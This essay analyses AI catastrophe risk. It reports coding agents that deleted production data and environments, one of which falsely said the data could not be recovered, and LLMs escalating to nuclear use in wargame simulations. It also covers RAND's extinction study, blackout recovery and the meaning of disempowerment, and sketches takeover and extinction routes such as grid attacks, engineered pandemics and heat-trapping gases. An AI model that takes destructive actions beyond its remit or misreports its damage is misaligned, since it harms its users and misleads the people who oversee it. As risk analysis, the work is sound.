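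In another incident, in December 2025, Amazon engineers let a coding agent called Kiro make changes to a system that customers use. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption, according to The Decoder, citing a Financial Times report. The interruption affected tools for managing costs, mainly in China according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon told Reuters that the cause was user error, "misconfigured access controls—not AI", as The Standard reported. Both accounts could be right, because a bad plan does damage only if the agent has the access to carry it out. Unlike the other two agents, Kiro doesn't appear to have broken any instruction.

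Not every victim has recovered what it lost. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season, leaving the makers with nothing to broadcast.

None of these agents appears to have gained anything from the damage. We can't use these cases to estimate how often agents fail, because newspapers don't report the jobs that go well.

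### Nuclear crises in simulation

Because researchers can't test an AI on a real catastrophe, some ask it to make decisions in an invented one. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted what the other would do, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Each player chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without first seeing the other's choice.

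The simulation also included accidents. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. Only the player whose action had changed knew it was an accident.

In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. Models threatened a full-scale nuclear attack in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, however badly it was losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule imposed it twice on GPT-5.2, which had chosen something less extreme. In one of those two cases, GPT-5.2 had issued a "final nuclear warning", one step below all-out war. Issuing that warning when an accident could escalate it was the kind of risk that the reckless AI took with the control software.

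GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Against the other models, it lost every game without a deadline and won 75% of those with one. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 had learned restraint in training but abandoned it when the alternative was certain defeat. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

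The rules encouraged escalation. The player that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a player with enough territory won. Weapons destroyed military forces, but civilian deaths didn't affect the score. A model that treated the exercise as a game was therefore right to escalate, and its choices don't show what it would do if it believed real cities were at stake. The Cold War setting may also have influenced the models, although Payne notes that they behaved very differently from one another in that same setting. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

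*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent study, found much more restraint. It gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that might escalate. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and how they described the danger, and asked every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats far more often, in 8% to 22% of answers.

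The gap between 95% and 2% is partly due to the first figure counting games and the second counting decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one use. The rest of the gap must have other causes, such as the scoring, the deadlines, the choice of models or the way each side reacted to the other.

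Jensen and colleagues also found the kind of inconsistency that interested Hägele and colleagues. A model's five answers to the same crisis question all agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some answers and neither in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least consistent, and 78% of its nuclear answers were to questions it had also given non-nuclear answers to. Gemini was the most consistent model and also the most willing to use nuclear weapons, so consistency wasn't a sign of caution.

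In this format, the models couldn't negotiate, ask for more information or see what happened next, and there were no human answers for comparison. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of crisis questions, models chose it 19% of the time. Neither study involved a model with control over weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so for now the results matter mainly for the advice that models might give leaders.

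### What would turn an accident into a catastrophe

Broad access is the most obvious way for a small error to have large effects. The PocketOS deletion did limited damage because PocketOS is one company. If the token had covered all of Railway's customers, the same guess could have destroyed all their data.

An AI can make a mistake too quickly for anyone to stop it halfway. An engineer who misreads a procedure will probably break one substation and hear about it before reaching the second, but an AI can send the same faulty command to thousands of substations in the nine seconds it took to delete PocketOS's data. Operators can add a delay by making the AI update one substation and wait a day before continuing, but they then lose some of the time they bought the AI to save.

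Many copies of one AI could also make the same error together, and the risk of this depends on whether their errors come from bias or variance. Suppose ten copies each run a regional grid, all receive the same maintenance notices, and 1% of their responses would black out a region. If the errors are pure variance, each copy has an independent 1% chance of failing on each notice. About one notice in ten causes a blackout somewhere, but the chance that all ten regions fail together is one in 10²⁰. If the errors are pure bias, every copy fails on the same notices, so one notice in a hundred blacks out all ten regions.

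A hot mess is therefore likely to cause many scattered accidents, while a shared bias is more likely to cause a single enormous one. Using different models in different regions would help only if they made different errors, and Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that different models make more similar errors as they become more capable. Scattered errors can also be catastrophic if the regions are connected, because a failure in one can overload the lines into the next.

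Voting protects against variance but not against bias. In one experiment by Hägele and colleagues, averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. They think this would often be impractical for agents, which usually can't undo an action and try again. Operators could still have several copies of the AI vote before it sends a dangerous command. If five copies each have an independent 1% chance of approving a ruinous command, the chance that at least three approve it is about one in 100,000, but all five will approve it if they share a bias towards doing so.

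The last condition is that the damage can't be reversed. Lemkin and Crane got their data back because a recoverable copy still existed, but engineers can't restore a burnt-out transformer from a backup. Irreversible damage isn't enough to make a catastrophe, as the lost TV season shows, and neither is widespread damage. A fault that switched off every grid in the world for ten minutes would kill some people, but most places would recover quickly if the equipment still worked.

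### Harm before understanding

Heninger's argument that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI assumes that the AI can work this out. One reader who discussed the essay was more worried about an AI that couldn't, and compared the result to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. The reader imagined a successor to ChaosGPT, an AI agent that someone told in 2023 to destroy humanity. The successor plays the part of an evil AI without thinking through the consequences, and seizes a large share of the world's computers, communications and power supply. When it later needs maintenance, it tries to contact the people who could do it, but nobody answers and the phones don't work.

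The weakest AI system that could do the most harm would be capable enough to cause a disaster but not capable enough to avoid damaging its own interests. If AIs gain the first ability before the second, there will be a period in which self-preservation offers no protection against such disasters. This period could begin before any AI is able to take over the world.

Another reader replied to Heninger that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would be competent enough to have secured its independence first. This reply is reasonable if the AI has to plan the whole attack, because breaking into the grids of several continents and hiding from defenders takes a lot of foresight. An AI with that much foresight would probably realise that its data centres need electricity.

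An AI that operators have already connected to the grids doesn't need such foresight. The PocketOS agent deleted a company's records, apparently without knowing where the command would take effect. It had the power to do so because it had a token, which it could use without understanding Railway's storage. The dangerous period could therefore be long for AIs that people give access to, and short or absent for AIs that have to gain access themselves.

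### Whether small errors give enough warning

The most natural reply is that people will notice and correct such errors while they are small. An AI that doesn't understand what it is doing will probably destroy many databases before anyone gives it control of a continent's power grid. Replit and Railway both changed their systems within days of an accident. Unlike a scheming AI, which might hide its errors until it is powerful, a clumsy one has no reason to hide them, so its failures in testing should be a fair guide to its failures in use.

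This reply is strong when errors come from variance. If an AI fails at random on one task in a hundred, a few hundred trials will almost certainly reveal the problem. Frequent small accidents would also make operators reluctant to give the AI more access.

But companies don't always learn from each other's accidents. Nine months after a Replit agent working on a test version deleted live data, an agent from a different company did much the same at PocketOS, on a cloud service that did not yet guard against it. The Replit agent also said, falsely, that the data could not be recovered, which could have made the damage permanent if Lemkin had believed it. People who rely on an AI to tell them what went wrong may correct its errors more slowly.

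Errors that come from a shared bias may come without small warnings. If every copy of an AI fails only when two rare faults coincide, all the copies will look perfectly reliable until then, and their good behaviour will encourage operators to give the AI more access and fewer checks. But a good record is less informative than it seems. An AI with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a blackout each night would have about a 5% chance of running for 3,000 nights, more than eight years, without causing one.

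Engineers can test the AI under rare conditions by running it on a simulated grid with storms, false readings and contradictory orders, but they have to think of the right conditions to simulate. Someone who had watched GPT-5.2 only in Payne's games without deadlines would have judged it the most restrained of the three models, and might not have thought to add a deadline.

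## How much an AI that can only destroy could destroy

An AI has a destroy-only capability if it can wreck infrastructure or kill people but can't govern, produce or rebuild. For example, it might be able to black out several continents but be unable to run anything afterwards. Most deaths from a long blackout would come weeks or months after the attack. By then the AI's own data centres would probably have run out of fuel, so the death toll would depend largely on how people coped after the AI shut down.

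Mass death doesn't always end a civilisation. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that an event killing 10% of humanity, about 830 million people, would probably not permanently change civilisation's course.

*What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?* (Luisa Rodriguez, 2020) defines collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems at the same time for more than six months. These systems include industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and government. A collapse is permanent if the survivors never recover. Sienicki and Sienicki note that recovery doesn't have to bring back today's institutions or technologies.

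Extinction means that nobody is left, so even a 99.99% death rate would fall well short of it. Of about 8.3 billion people, some 830,000 would survive, roughly the population of San Francisco. Rodriguez thinks between 100 and 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes, would have enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. An attack would leave fewer than 1,000 people only if fewer than one in 8.3 million survived.

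| Share killed | Survivors | Rodriguez's view of the chance of extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, infrastructure intact | 4.15 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90%, with ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter | 830 million | Very unlikely |
| 99.99%, with similar damage | 830,000 | Fairly unlikely |
| 99.999% | 83,000 | Below 50% |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 | Above 50% |

### The RAND study

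In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. Vermeer recounts in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they tried to disprove this by examining how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change, considering only complete extinction.

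RAND's "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people live in too many places for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout couldn't cover all of the world's farmland.

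The team took pandemics more seriously. Vermeer writes that a combination of pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality. The AI would have difficulty reaching communities that isolated themselves once they heard about the disease. According to passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team couldn't rule out a pandemic as a route to extinction or determine whether it was a likely one.

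Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable, whereas people could survive ordinary global warming by moving towards the poles. The team called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, although they couldn't see what an AI would contribute to it.

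Vermeer and his coauthors concluded that an AI could wipe out humanity only if it had all four of the following: extinction as an objective, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

If that is right, most of the cases in this report would not end in human extinction. A reckless or mistaken AI isn't trying to cause it. An AI that retaliates or wants to protect animals from people might be, but it couldn't keep operating without human maintainers unless it was already self-sufficient.

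The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) states that all three threats require human action, whereas Vermeer and colleagues allowed in their study that capable robots could replace human helpers. The column also quotes Vermeer as saying recently that predictions of extinction by AI are "better understood as prophecies", because they all rely on untestable assumptions. This is a fair complaint, but it also applies to the study's more comforting findings, since nobody can test whether isolated communities would stay isolated for long enough.

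### Why control matters so much

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply published by the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. When German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died and a country of 9 million surrendered, so roughly 0.01% of the population had to die for the rest to lose control. The reply argues that an AI in control could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. In the discussion afterwards, a defender of the reply said that the AI would have billions of years to do this.

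This is a good objection to the study as an assessment of AI takeover. Killing 830,000 scattered survivors is hard for an attacker in a hurry, but much easier for a ruler who can count them, move them and control their food.

The argument doesn't carry over to an AI that never gains control. The Dutch surrendered in 1940 because the German army was still there and threatening to bomb Utrecht next. If the German state had vanished that night, there would have been nobody to surrender to. Similarly, an AI that blacks out several continents and loses its own power a week later can't order anyone to do anything after that week, and every plan that needs more time fails.

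The Observatory's other main objection does carry over. The RAND team gave no reason why a very advanced AI would limit itself to three methods that people already know about. A reader answered that the Observatory's reply should have given an example of another method. People can't reasonably be expected to predict the inventions of something much cleverer than they are, but a doomed AI would need an unusual invention, one that would keep working all over the world with nobody operating it.

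### One attack or a long campaign

Suppose an attack leaves 830 communities of 1,000 people each, and an AI that is still running can find and destroy half of the remaining communities every month. After three months, about 104 remain. After about a year, there is a four-in-five chance that the AI has destroyed them all. If its backup fuel runs out after a week, about 700 communities will remain.

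Heninger's point about dependence applies here too. The RAND team expected that an AI using machines it controlled to spread disease would lose its infrastructure once enough people had died. It would then lose its ability to hunt for survivors at about the time it needed to start.

An AI that can't run a campaign could cause extinction only by leaving behind something that keeps killing people without its help until no one is left. Whether anything could do this depends on how long its effects last and how far they reach.

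A disease spreads without help, but it needs new people to infect. Once everyone within reach has died or recovered, it usually disappears, and isolated communities can reopen. A disease that survived for years in animals or soil would be more dangerous.

Fallout from nuclear weapons lasts longer but covers less ground. Rodriguez cites a 1983 estimate that a war using 10,000 megatons would make about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere's area lethal to adults. American and Russian arsenals now hold closer to 2,500 megatons, so scaling the estimate in proportion gives 7.5%. This could still kill billions, because 95% of people live on 10% of the land. About 440 civilian nuclear reactors could add to the contamination if their operators were dead and their backup cooling failed. Rodriguez doubts this would happen on a large scale and notes that Australia has only one reactor.

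The cold after a nuclear war would reach much further. In the models Rodriguez cites, temperatures fall by 10 to 30 degrees Celsius in the Northern Hemisphere and by 5 to 10 degrees in the Southern. Farming might continue in New Zealand, Australia and perhaps parts of South America and central Africa. The cold would last ten years at most. Rodriguez estimates that even the scarcest stored supplies would in theory last 800,000 survivors 50 years, although much of the food would spoil well before then. Some survivors could therefore live on stored supplies until the cold ended.

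Extreme heating is different because the gases stay in the air for centuries, long after any supplies have gone. The RAND team's list of requirements also looks too strict here for an AI that doesn't expect to survive. Vermeer says the AI must outlast people because it would have to take follow-up actions. It would need to hunt down survivors of a catastrophic war or plague, but not survivors of lethal heat in the same way. According to The Sociable, the team's minimum requirements for the heating scenario don't include the AI's ability to survive without people.

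An AI that wanted this result would also need a long campaign, but it would have to do all of the work before the disaster instead of after it. It would have to produce chemicals on a large scale for as long as it took to make the gases, while hiding the purpose from the people involved and from anyone measuring the atmosphere. A sudden attack on the grids couldn't achieve this, because it would shut down the factories.

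An AI could also combine the attacks. The RAND team noted that each one then wouldn't need to be as deadly. If two disasters each killed 99% of people at random, one person in 10,000 would survive, or about 830,000 people. More would probably survive in practice, because someone on a remote island is likely to escape both.

Sienicki and Sienicki break the path to extinction into steps and argue that each needs its own argument. Even if an AI could cause a worldwide disaster, someone predicting extinction still has to explain why nobody could stop the disaster from spreading, why no group would adapt, and why nothing would survive that people could use to recover. If several of these steps are doubtful, extinction is much less likely than disaster. For example, four steps that are each 30% likely, given the ones before, have a combined probability of less than 1%.

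### What happens when the electricity stops

A blackout harms people mostly by disrupting other systems that depend on electricity. Lifts and traffic lights stop at once, and home ventilators stop within hours. Hospitals have generators, but usually only enough fuel for a few days. Water towers drain, sewage plants overflow, and filling stations can't pump the fuel that delivery lorries need. After some weeks, people who rely on insulin or dialysis are dying in large numbers, and shops have long been empty. If the power stays off for a growing season, farmers have trouble getting fertiliser and diesel and irrigating their crops.

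Real blackouts give some idea of the early deaths. The August 2003 blackout in New York City lasted little more than a day, and the researchers Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that it caused about 90 extra deaths in a city of 8 million. In Puerto Rico, Hurricane Maria destroyed much of the grid in September 2017. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 extra deaths over roughly the next five months, or about 0.09% of the population. Wrecked houses and roads also caused some of those deaths.

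If the whole world suffered the same death rate, about 7.5 million people would die. A worldwide blackout of that length would surely kill many more, because Puerto Rico received food, generators and repair crews from the mainland. *Space Weather Effects on Critical Infrastructure* (2023) makes this point about solar storms, which can damage grids across the planet, so that the countries that would normally send help all need it themselves.

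At the other extreme, people in American debates about attacks on the grid often claim that a year without electricity would kill up to 90% of Americans. The figure comes from a 2008 congressional hearing, where a congressman cited it from a novel and the head of a government commission said it was in the right range. Nobody has shown this with data, and no modern country has gone through anything comparable. Even if the figure were right and applied to the whole world, 830 million people would survive.

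It almost certainly wouldn't apply everywhere. Roughly 700 million people have no electricity, and Rodriguez estimates that between one and two billion are subsistence farmers, who grow most of what they eat. Many of them use imported medicines, fuel or fertiliser, so they would suffer too. But a village that draws water from a hand pump would lose much less than a city of ten million whose taps stopped working.

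Rodriguez expects people to cooperate in most disasters, as sociologists usually find, but to compete violently after a global collapse, because no help would be coming and there wouldn't be enough food for everyone. By Rodriguez's very rough estimate, existing food stocks would feed billions of people for several months to a year. Those stocks could last through a two-week blackout but not a two-year one, so the speed of repair matters more than almost anything the AI does on the first night.

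### How quickly people could repair the damage

Recovery can be quick if the equipment survives. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their power within seconds. Operators restarted the grid using hydroelectric plants and electricity from France and Morocco, and most customers had power again by the next morning.

Limited attacks may also do less damage than people fear. *Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (2022) simulates an attack on New York State's grid. Neither the attack nor a heatwave affected other parts of the economy on its own. Together, in the worst version, they cost the state at least 2.7% of a day's output. But the model covers a grid that still basically works, so it is little guide to the effects of losing several grids for months.

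Ruined grid equipment can take months or years to replace. After Hurricane Maria, Puerto Rico needed about eleven months to restore electricity to nearly everyone, even with outside help and only 3.3 million people to serve. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and in recent years buyers have often waited two to four years for one.

Suppose an attack destroys 10,000 such transformers, and the world's factories can normally make 2,000 a year. Replacing them would take five years. If three-quarters of that factory capacity is in the blacked-out regions, production falls to 500 a year and replacement takes 20 years. However, engineers would shorten the delay by sending the first new transformers to the factories and moving spare equipment from places that could manage without it. Restoring even a tenth of the normal supply could prevent a large share of the deaths if it reached the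 water pumps, hospitals, refineries and fertiliser plants.

Repairing the grids depends on engineers being alive, fed and willing to come to work, and on the damage happening only once. An AI that was still active could break the grids again as fast as people repaired them. Repairs could continue if the AI had shut itself down, and destroying its own data centres would probably help people recover more than anything else it could do.

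People might not know that the AI had gone, though. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible proved key to shaping the international response. If a nuclear-armed government wrongly blamed a rival, people could do far more damage than the AI had. Engineers would also have to decide whether to trust any computer that the AI might have tampered with.

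### Losing the networks

Losing the internet while the power stayed on would probably kill far fewer people than a blackout of the same length. The Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* lists attacks on financial systems and power grids as catastrophes that could break down the social order without causing extinction. Without the internet, card payments and wages would stop, and supermarkets would lose the software that sends orders to their suppliers. But the food would still exist, the water would still run, and people could fall back on cash, paper records and radio. Many would still die from delayed medical care and missed deliveries.

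The two systems are linked, however, because routers and phone masts need electricity. A long blackout takes the networks down once their batteries and generators fail. *Characterizing the Role of Power Grids in Internet Resilience* (2023) reports that solar storms, extreme weather and electromagnetic pulses also threaten communications directly, though less than they threaten the grid. After such an event, some communications equipment would probably still work once it had power, and people could use it to coordinate repairs.

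An AI attacking deliberately might disable the power grid and the telecoms network together. Grid engineers would then have to restart power stations without knowing what was happening elsewhere on the grid, and they need that information to avoid causing another failure. Telecoms engineers, meanwhile, would be waiting for power. Radios and satellite phones would help, but repairs would be slower than if either system had survived.

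### Whether the survivors would last

If repair fails and civilisation collapses, Rodriguez expects fighting and hunger to continue until the population falls to a level that the land and leftover supplies can feed. Advanced subsistence farming could support as many as three billion people in a normal climate, and hunting and gathering about ten million. The survivors would have what Rodriguez calls a grace period, in which they could live on stored goods while learning to produce their own food.

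The survivors might not learn the skills they need in time. In the 1840s, the more than 100 well-equipped sailors of the Franklin expedition died in parts of the Arctic where Inuit hunters lived comfortably. But Rodriguez found that a popular survival manual contains most of the knowledge such expeditions lacked. Someone who has read how to hunt seals may still be unable to do it, but only some of the survivors would have to succeed.

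Rodriguez's main argument is about how many groups would have to die out. If 830,000 people lived in 830 groups of 1,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is about one in 4,000. If the same people lived in 83 groups of 10,000, that chance would rise to 43%. Rodriguez finds it implausible that groups of 10,000 would be so likely to die out. If each had a 90% chance instead, the chance of losing them all would fall to about one in 6,000.

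These calculations assume that each group's fate is independent of the others', and Rodriguez warns that they underestimate the danger if it isn't. A changed climate, for example, would affect villages in Peru and Kenya alike. If there is a 5% chance that some shared condition makes farming impossible everywhere, the chance of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are.

An AI that hunted survivors would be a shared danger of this kind, because it could use what it learned from finding one group to find the next. An AI that had destroyed itself couldn't do this, so Rodriguez's assumption of independence is much more reasonable for destruction without gain than for a war that the AI wins, provided the attack leaves no lasting worldwide hazard.

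Survivors would also need to find partners outside their small groups. If 800,000 people were spread evenly in groups of ten, Rodriguez calculates, each group would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. Oceans and mountains would make this harder, and fear of infection might keep groups apart. But people tend to gather at rivers, roads and the ruins of cities. Even a population below the usual genetic minimum can recover. About ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from a population of about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

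Rodriguez calls this work a first step, and some of its sections are based on only an hour or two of research. It covers extinction within about a generation and leaves out second catastrophes and centuries of stagnation.

### Whether civilisation would return

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord is fairly optimistic about what would happen after that, because he thinks rebuilding civilisation would in many ways be easier than building it the first time. Survivors would inherit domesticated crops and animals, and could take iron from the ruins of cities without smelting ore. They would know from books and machines what was possible. Civilisation has also developed independently several times, which suggests that it doesn't require extraordinary luck.

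*Population after a catastrophe*, a report from the research group CEARCH, is more pessimistic. It points out that industry has already used up much of the fossil fuel that would give a new industrial society cheap energy. Reading a book about hydroelectric plants also doesn't teach someone to run one. Heninger thinks an AI would struggle to replace this kind of unwritten knowledge, and human survivors would lose it too if a disaster killed the engineers.

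CEARCH worries more about low birth rates. People in rich countries have small families partly for cultural reasons, and CEARCH expects these habits to outlast a disaster. If women had an average of four children who survived to adulthood, the population would double every generation and could grow from one billion to eight billion in three generations. At the growth rates of the late Middle Ages, the same recovery would take about 2,000 years.

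At those rates, 830,000 people would take about 13 generations, or roughly 400 years, to grow back to eight billion in the fast case, and almost 9,000 years in the slow one. But a civilisation doesn't need that many people. Fewer than one billion were alive when the Industrial Revolution began, so a smaller population might still rebuild most of what matters.

Readers of the CEARCH report questioned whether even losing 90% of the population would return everyone to a preindustrial life, since some regions might keep their factories. The author agreed that this was possible but thought it would be difficult, because no country has all the resources that modern industry uses. The author also thought that losing only 10% might be enough to cause a global collapse, for example if governments banned food exports and global trade stopped. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological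 Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion about a loss of that size, and there is very little historical evidence to settle the question. The Black Death killed a far larger share of Europeans without ending European civilisation, but their towns didn't depend on factories on other continents.

Simulations can't settle it either. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) model ten possible futures over 1,000 years. In two, resources never shrink and disasters never happen. In the other eight, a civilisation uses up resources and collapses if they run out or, in some scenarios, if a random disaster strikes. It then loses part of its technology, lies dormant for some decades, and starts again with a fraction of its original resources. The share of time the civilisation is active depends most on that fraction and on the rate of resource use.

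One of their scenarios shows why. A civilization begins with 700 units of resources and uses 1.5 a year, so it lasts about 467 years if no disaster strikes first. Seventy years after the collapse, it restarts with 10% of its original resources, which last only 47 years. From then on it is active about 40% of the time. If it could restart with 35%, as in two of the other scenarios, each active period would last 163 years and it would be active about 70% of the time.

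But Blanco and colleagues chose these values to fit their scenarios rather than estimating them from real collapses. The model also restarts every collapsed civilisation after a delay, so it can show what would strengthen or weaken recovery but not whether recovery would happen.

A slow recovery is dangerous mainly because it leaves more time for something else to go wrong. The RAND team warned that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. If the survivors faced a 5% chance of extinction every century, the total risk would be about 19% over a 400-year recovery and 99% over a 9,000-year one.

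Natural dangers alone can't pose an extinction risk anywhere near 5% a century. Humans lived in small numbers for more than 2,000 centuries, and at that rate they would almost certainly have died out. At 0.05% a century, the risk over 9,000 years would be only about 4%. A much higher risk would have to come from something early humans never faced, such as a badly altered climate, an engineered disease that survives in animals, or stockpiles of weapons that still work.

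## Whether ruin that puts no one in control counts as disempowerment

Suppose an AI attacks the world's power grids and loses its own electricity in the second week. The attack leaves 830,000 people alive in scattered villages, and their descendants never rebuild an industrial civilisation. Nobody gives the villagers orders. They choose their own leaders and plant what they like, but they can't make antibiotics and have little hope of stopping the next epidemic.

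Whether the AI has disempowered humanity depends on what "disempowered" means. In the relational sense, humans are disempowered when AIs hold power over them. Carlsmith uses the word this way when warning that humans could end up permanently disempowered "relative to the power-seeking systems we've created". In the absolute sense, humans are disempowered when they lose the ability to shape their own future, regardless of who, if anyone, gains power. The villagers are disempowered only in the absolute sense.

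In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use similar words for a different contrast. They call disempowerment "relative" when people stay rich but AIs make a growing share of economic decisions, and "absolute" when people struggle to afford food and energy in an economy that serves AIs. In both cases an AI economy is thriving, whereas no AI controls the villagers.

### Power over people and power to do things

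Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, starts from a distinction philosophers draw between "power to" and "power over". Power to is the capacity to do a wide range of things. Someone has power over you if they can get you to do things you otherwise wouldn't. A basketball coach has power over the players, but they agreed to it and benefit from it. Bales calls power over someone "domination" when it is illegitimate.

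Power over others always comes at someone's expense, because one party can dominate only if another is dominated, but the power to do things doesn't have to. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer becomes rich and can do more, and the patients can do more too. Bales concludes that AIs could gain a lot of power without disempowering anyone. People can also lose the power to do things without anyone gaining it, as when a city's water pumps stop because the transformers have burnt out.

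Carlsmith's comparison with chimpanzees is the best argument for the relational meaning of "disempowerment". No single person or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees are disempowered relative to humans because they "have been left out". A chimpanzee in a protected forest can climb and forage as well as its ancestors could, but people now decide whether the forest stays. If we measured only what chimpanzees can do, we would not detect their disempowerment until people started cutting the forest down. Bales, citing the philosopher Philip Pettit, accepts that one party can dominate another without ever using its power.

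The relational meaning also separates disempowerment from other disasters. An asteroid could leave the same villages with the same prospects, but few people would say it had disempowered humanity. The difference matters in practice because a ruler can notice that people are rebuilding and stop them.

The absolute meaning better fits the case of a prisoner whose guard dies with the only key. Nobody has power over the prisoner any more, so on the relational meaning the prisoner is no longer disempowered, even though the door is still locked and nobody is bringing food. Being in someone's power is bad in large part because it limits what you can do, and those limits can remain after that person is gone.

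Carlsmith's definition of power also supports the absolute meaning. It covers anything, such as money or computers, that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, and Bales points out that this is clearly "power to". By that definition, the villagers have lost nearly all the power that humanity had. It would be odd to use one definition when AIs gain power and another when humans lose it. Reading "relative to" as a literal comparison also gives a strange result. The villagers have very little power but the dead AI has none, so humanity is more powerful relative to the AI than it was before the attack.

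Carlsmith was writing about AIs that survive and work to keep their power, so the phrase doesn't show how Carlsmith would classify the villages. Elsewhere in the report, Carlsmith lists widespread destruction, and even extinction, as ways of disempowering humans.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, come closest to defending the absolute meaning outright. They argue that humans can lose control "through sufficient AI disruption alone", even if no AI gains it. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that aren't a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. People can lose control by becoming unable to set goals, including by ceasing to exist, or by becoming unable to achieve them.

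The phrase "plausibly attainable" complicates the question. Chin and colleagues note that reaching the moon wasn't a plausible goal for most of history. Villagers who aim only for a good harvest and reliably get one seem to be in control. Chin and colleagues would reply that we always have to ask who is in control, and at what level. A village can control its harvest even when humanity as a whole has lost control over its survival.

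In the absolute sense, disempowerment also requires a loss. People in the year 1200 had no antibiotics either, but nobody had disempowered them, and their descendants developed modern medicine. The villagers are worse off than medieval farmers mainly because humanity has permanently lost options it once had.

### Where influential definitions draw the line

The fifth of the six premises in Carlsmith's argument for existential risk is that some misaligned power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. The sixth is that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. The fifth premise requires an AI to have sought power but doesn't explicitly require it to keep any. Suppose an AI shuts down electrical grids to stop armies from resisting it, and permanently ruins both humanity and itself. The fifth premise is then true if disempowerment only means losing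 power (the absolute meaning), but false if it means losing power to someone else (the relational meaning).

Carlsmith puts the sixth premise at 95%, given the others. One reason for doubt is that misaligned AIs might create a good future of their own, which would make humanity's loss of power less bad. That doubt disappears if no AI survives. Permanent ruin therefore satisfies the sixth premise more easily than a takeover does, though it satisfies the fifth less easily.

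Hadshar separates the same two steps. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung (2024) gives extinction as an example of permanent disempowerment, so on that usage people don't have to be living under AI rule to count as disempowered. But Dung expects AIs to try to disempower humanity because doing so is useful for many misaligned goals, and it is useful mainly to an AI that will still exist afterwards.

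Definitions of existential catastrophe usually don't depend on who wins. In *Existential Risk*, Bostrom counts a risk as existential if it could end Earth-originating intelligent life early or permanently destroy most of its potential to develop well. AIs built on Earth could presumably count as such life, so it would be debatable whether Bostrom's definition applied if they killed every human and then built a wonderful civilisation. It would be much harder to deny that the definition applied if the AIs died too.

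In *The Precipice*, Ord sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future they lock humanity into, which could be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation is stuck in a terrible form. The villagers live in the second kind of world, while people under a cruel AI would live in the third. Ord can count both as existential catastrophes without deciding what "disempowerment" means.

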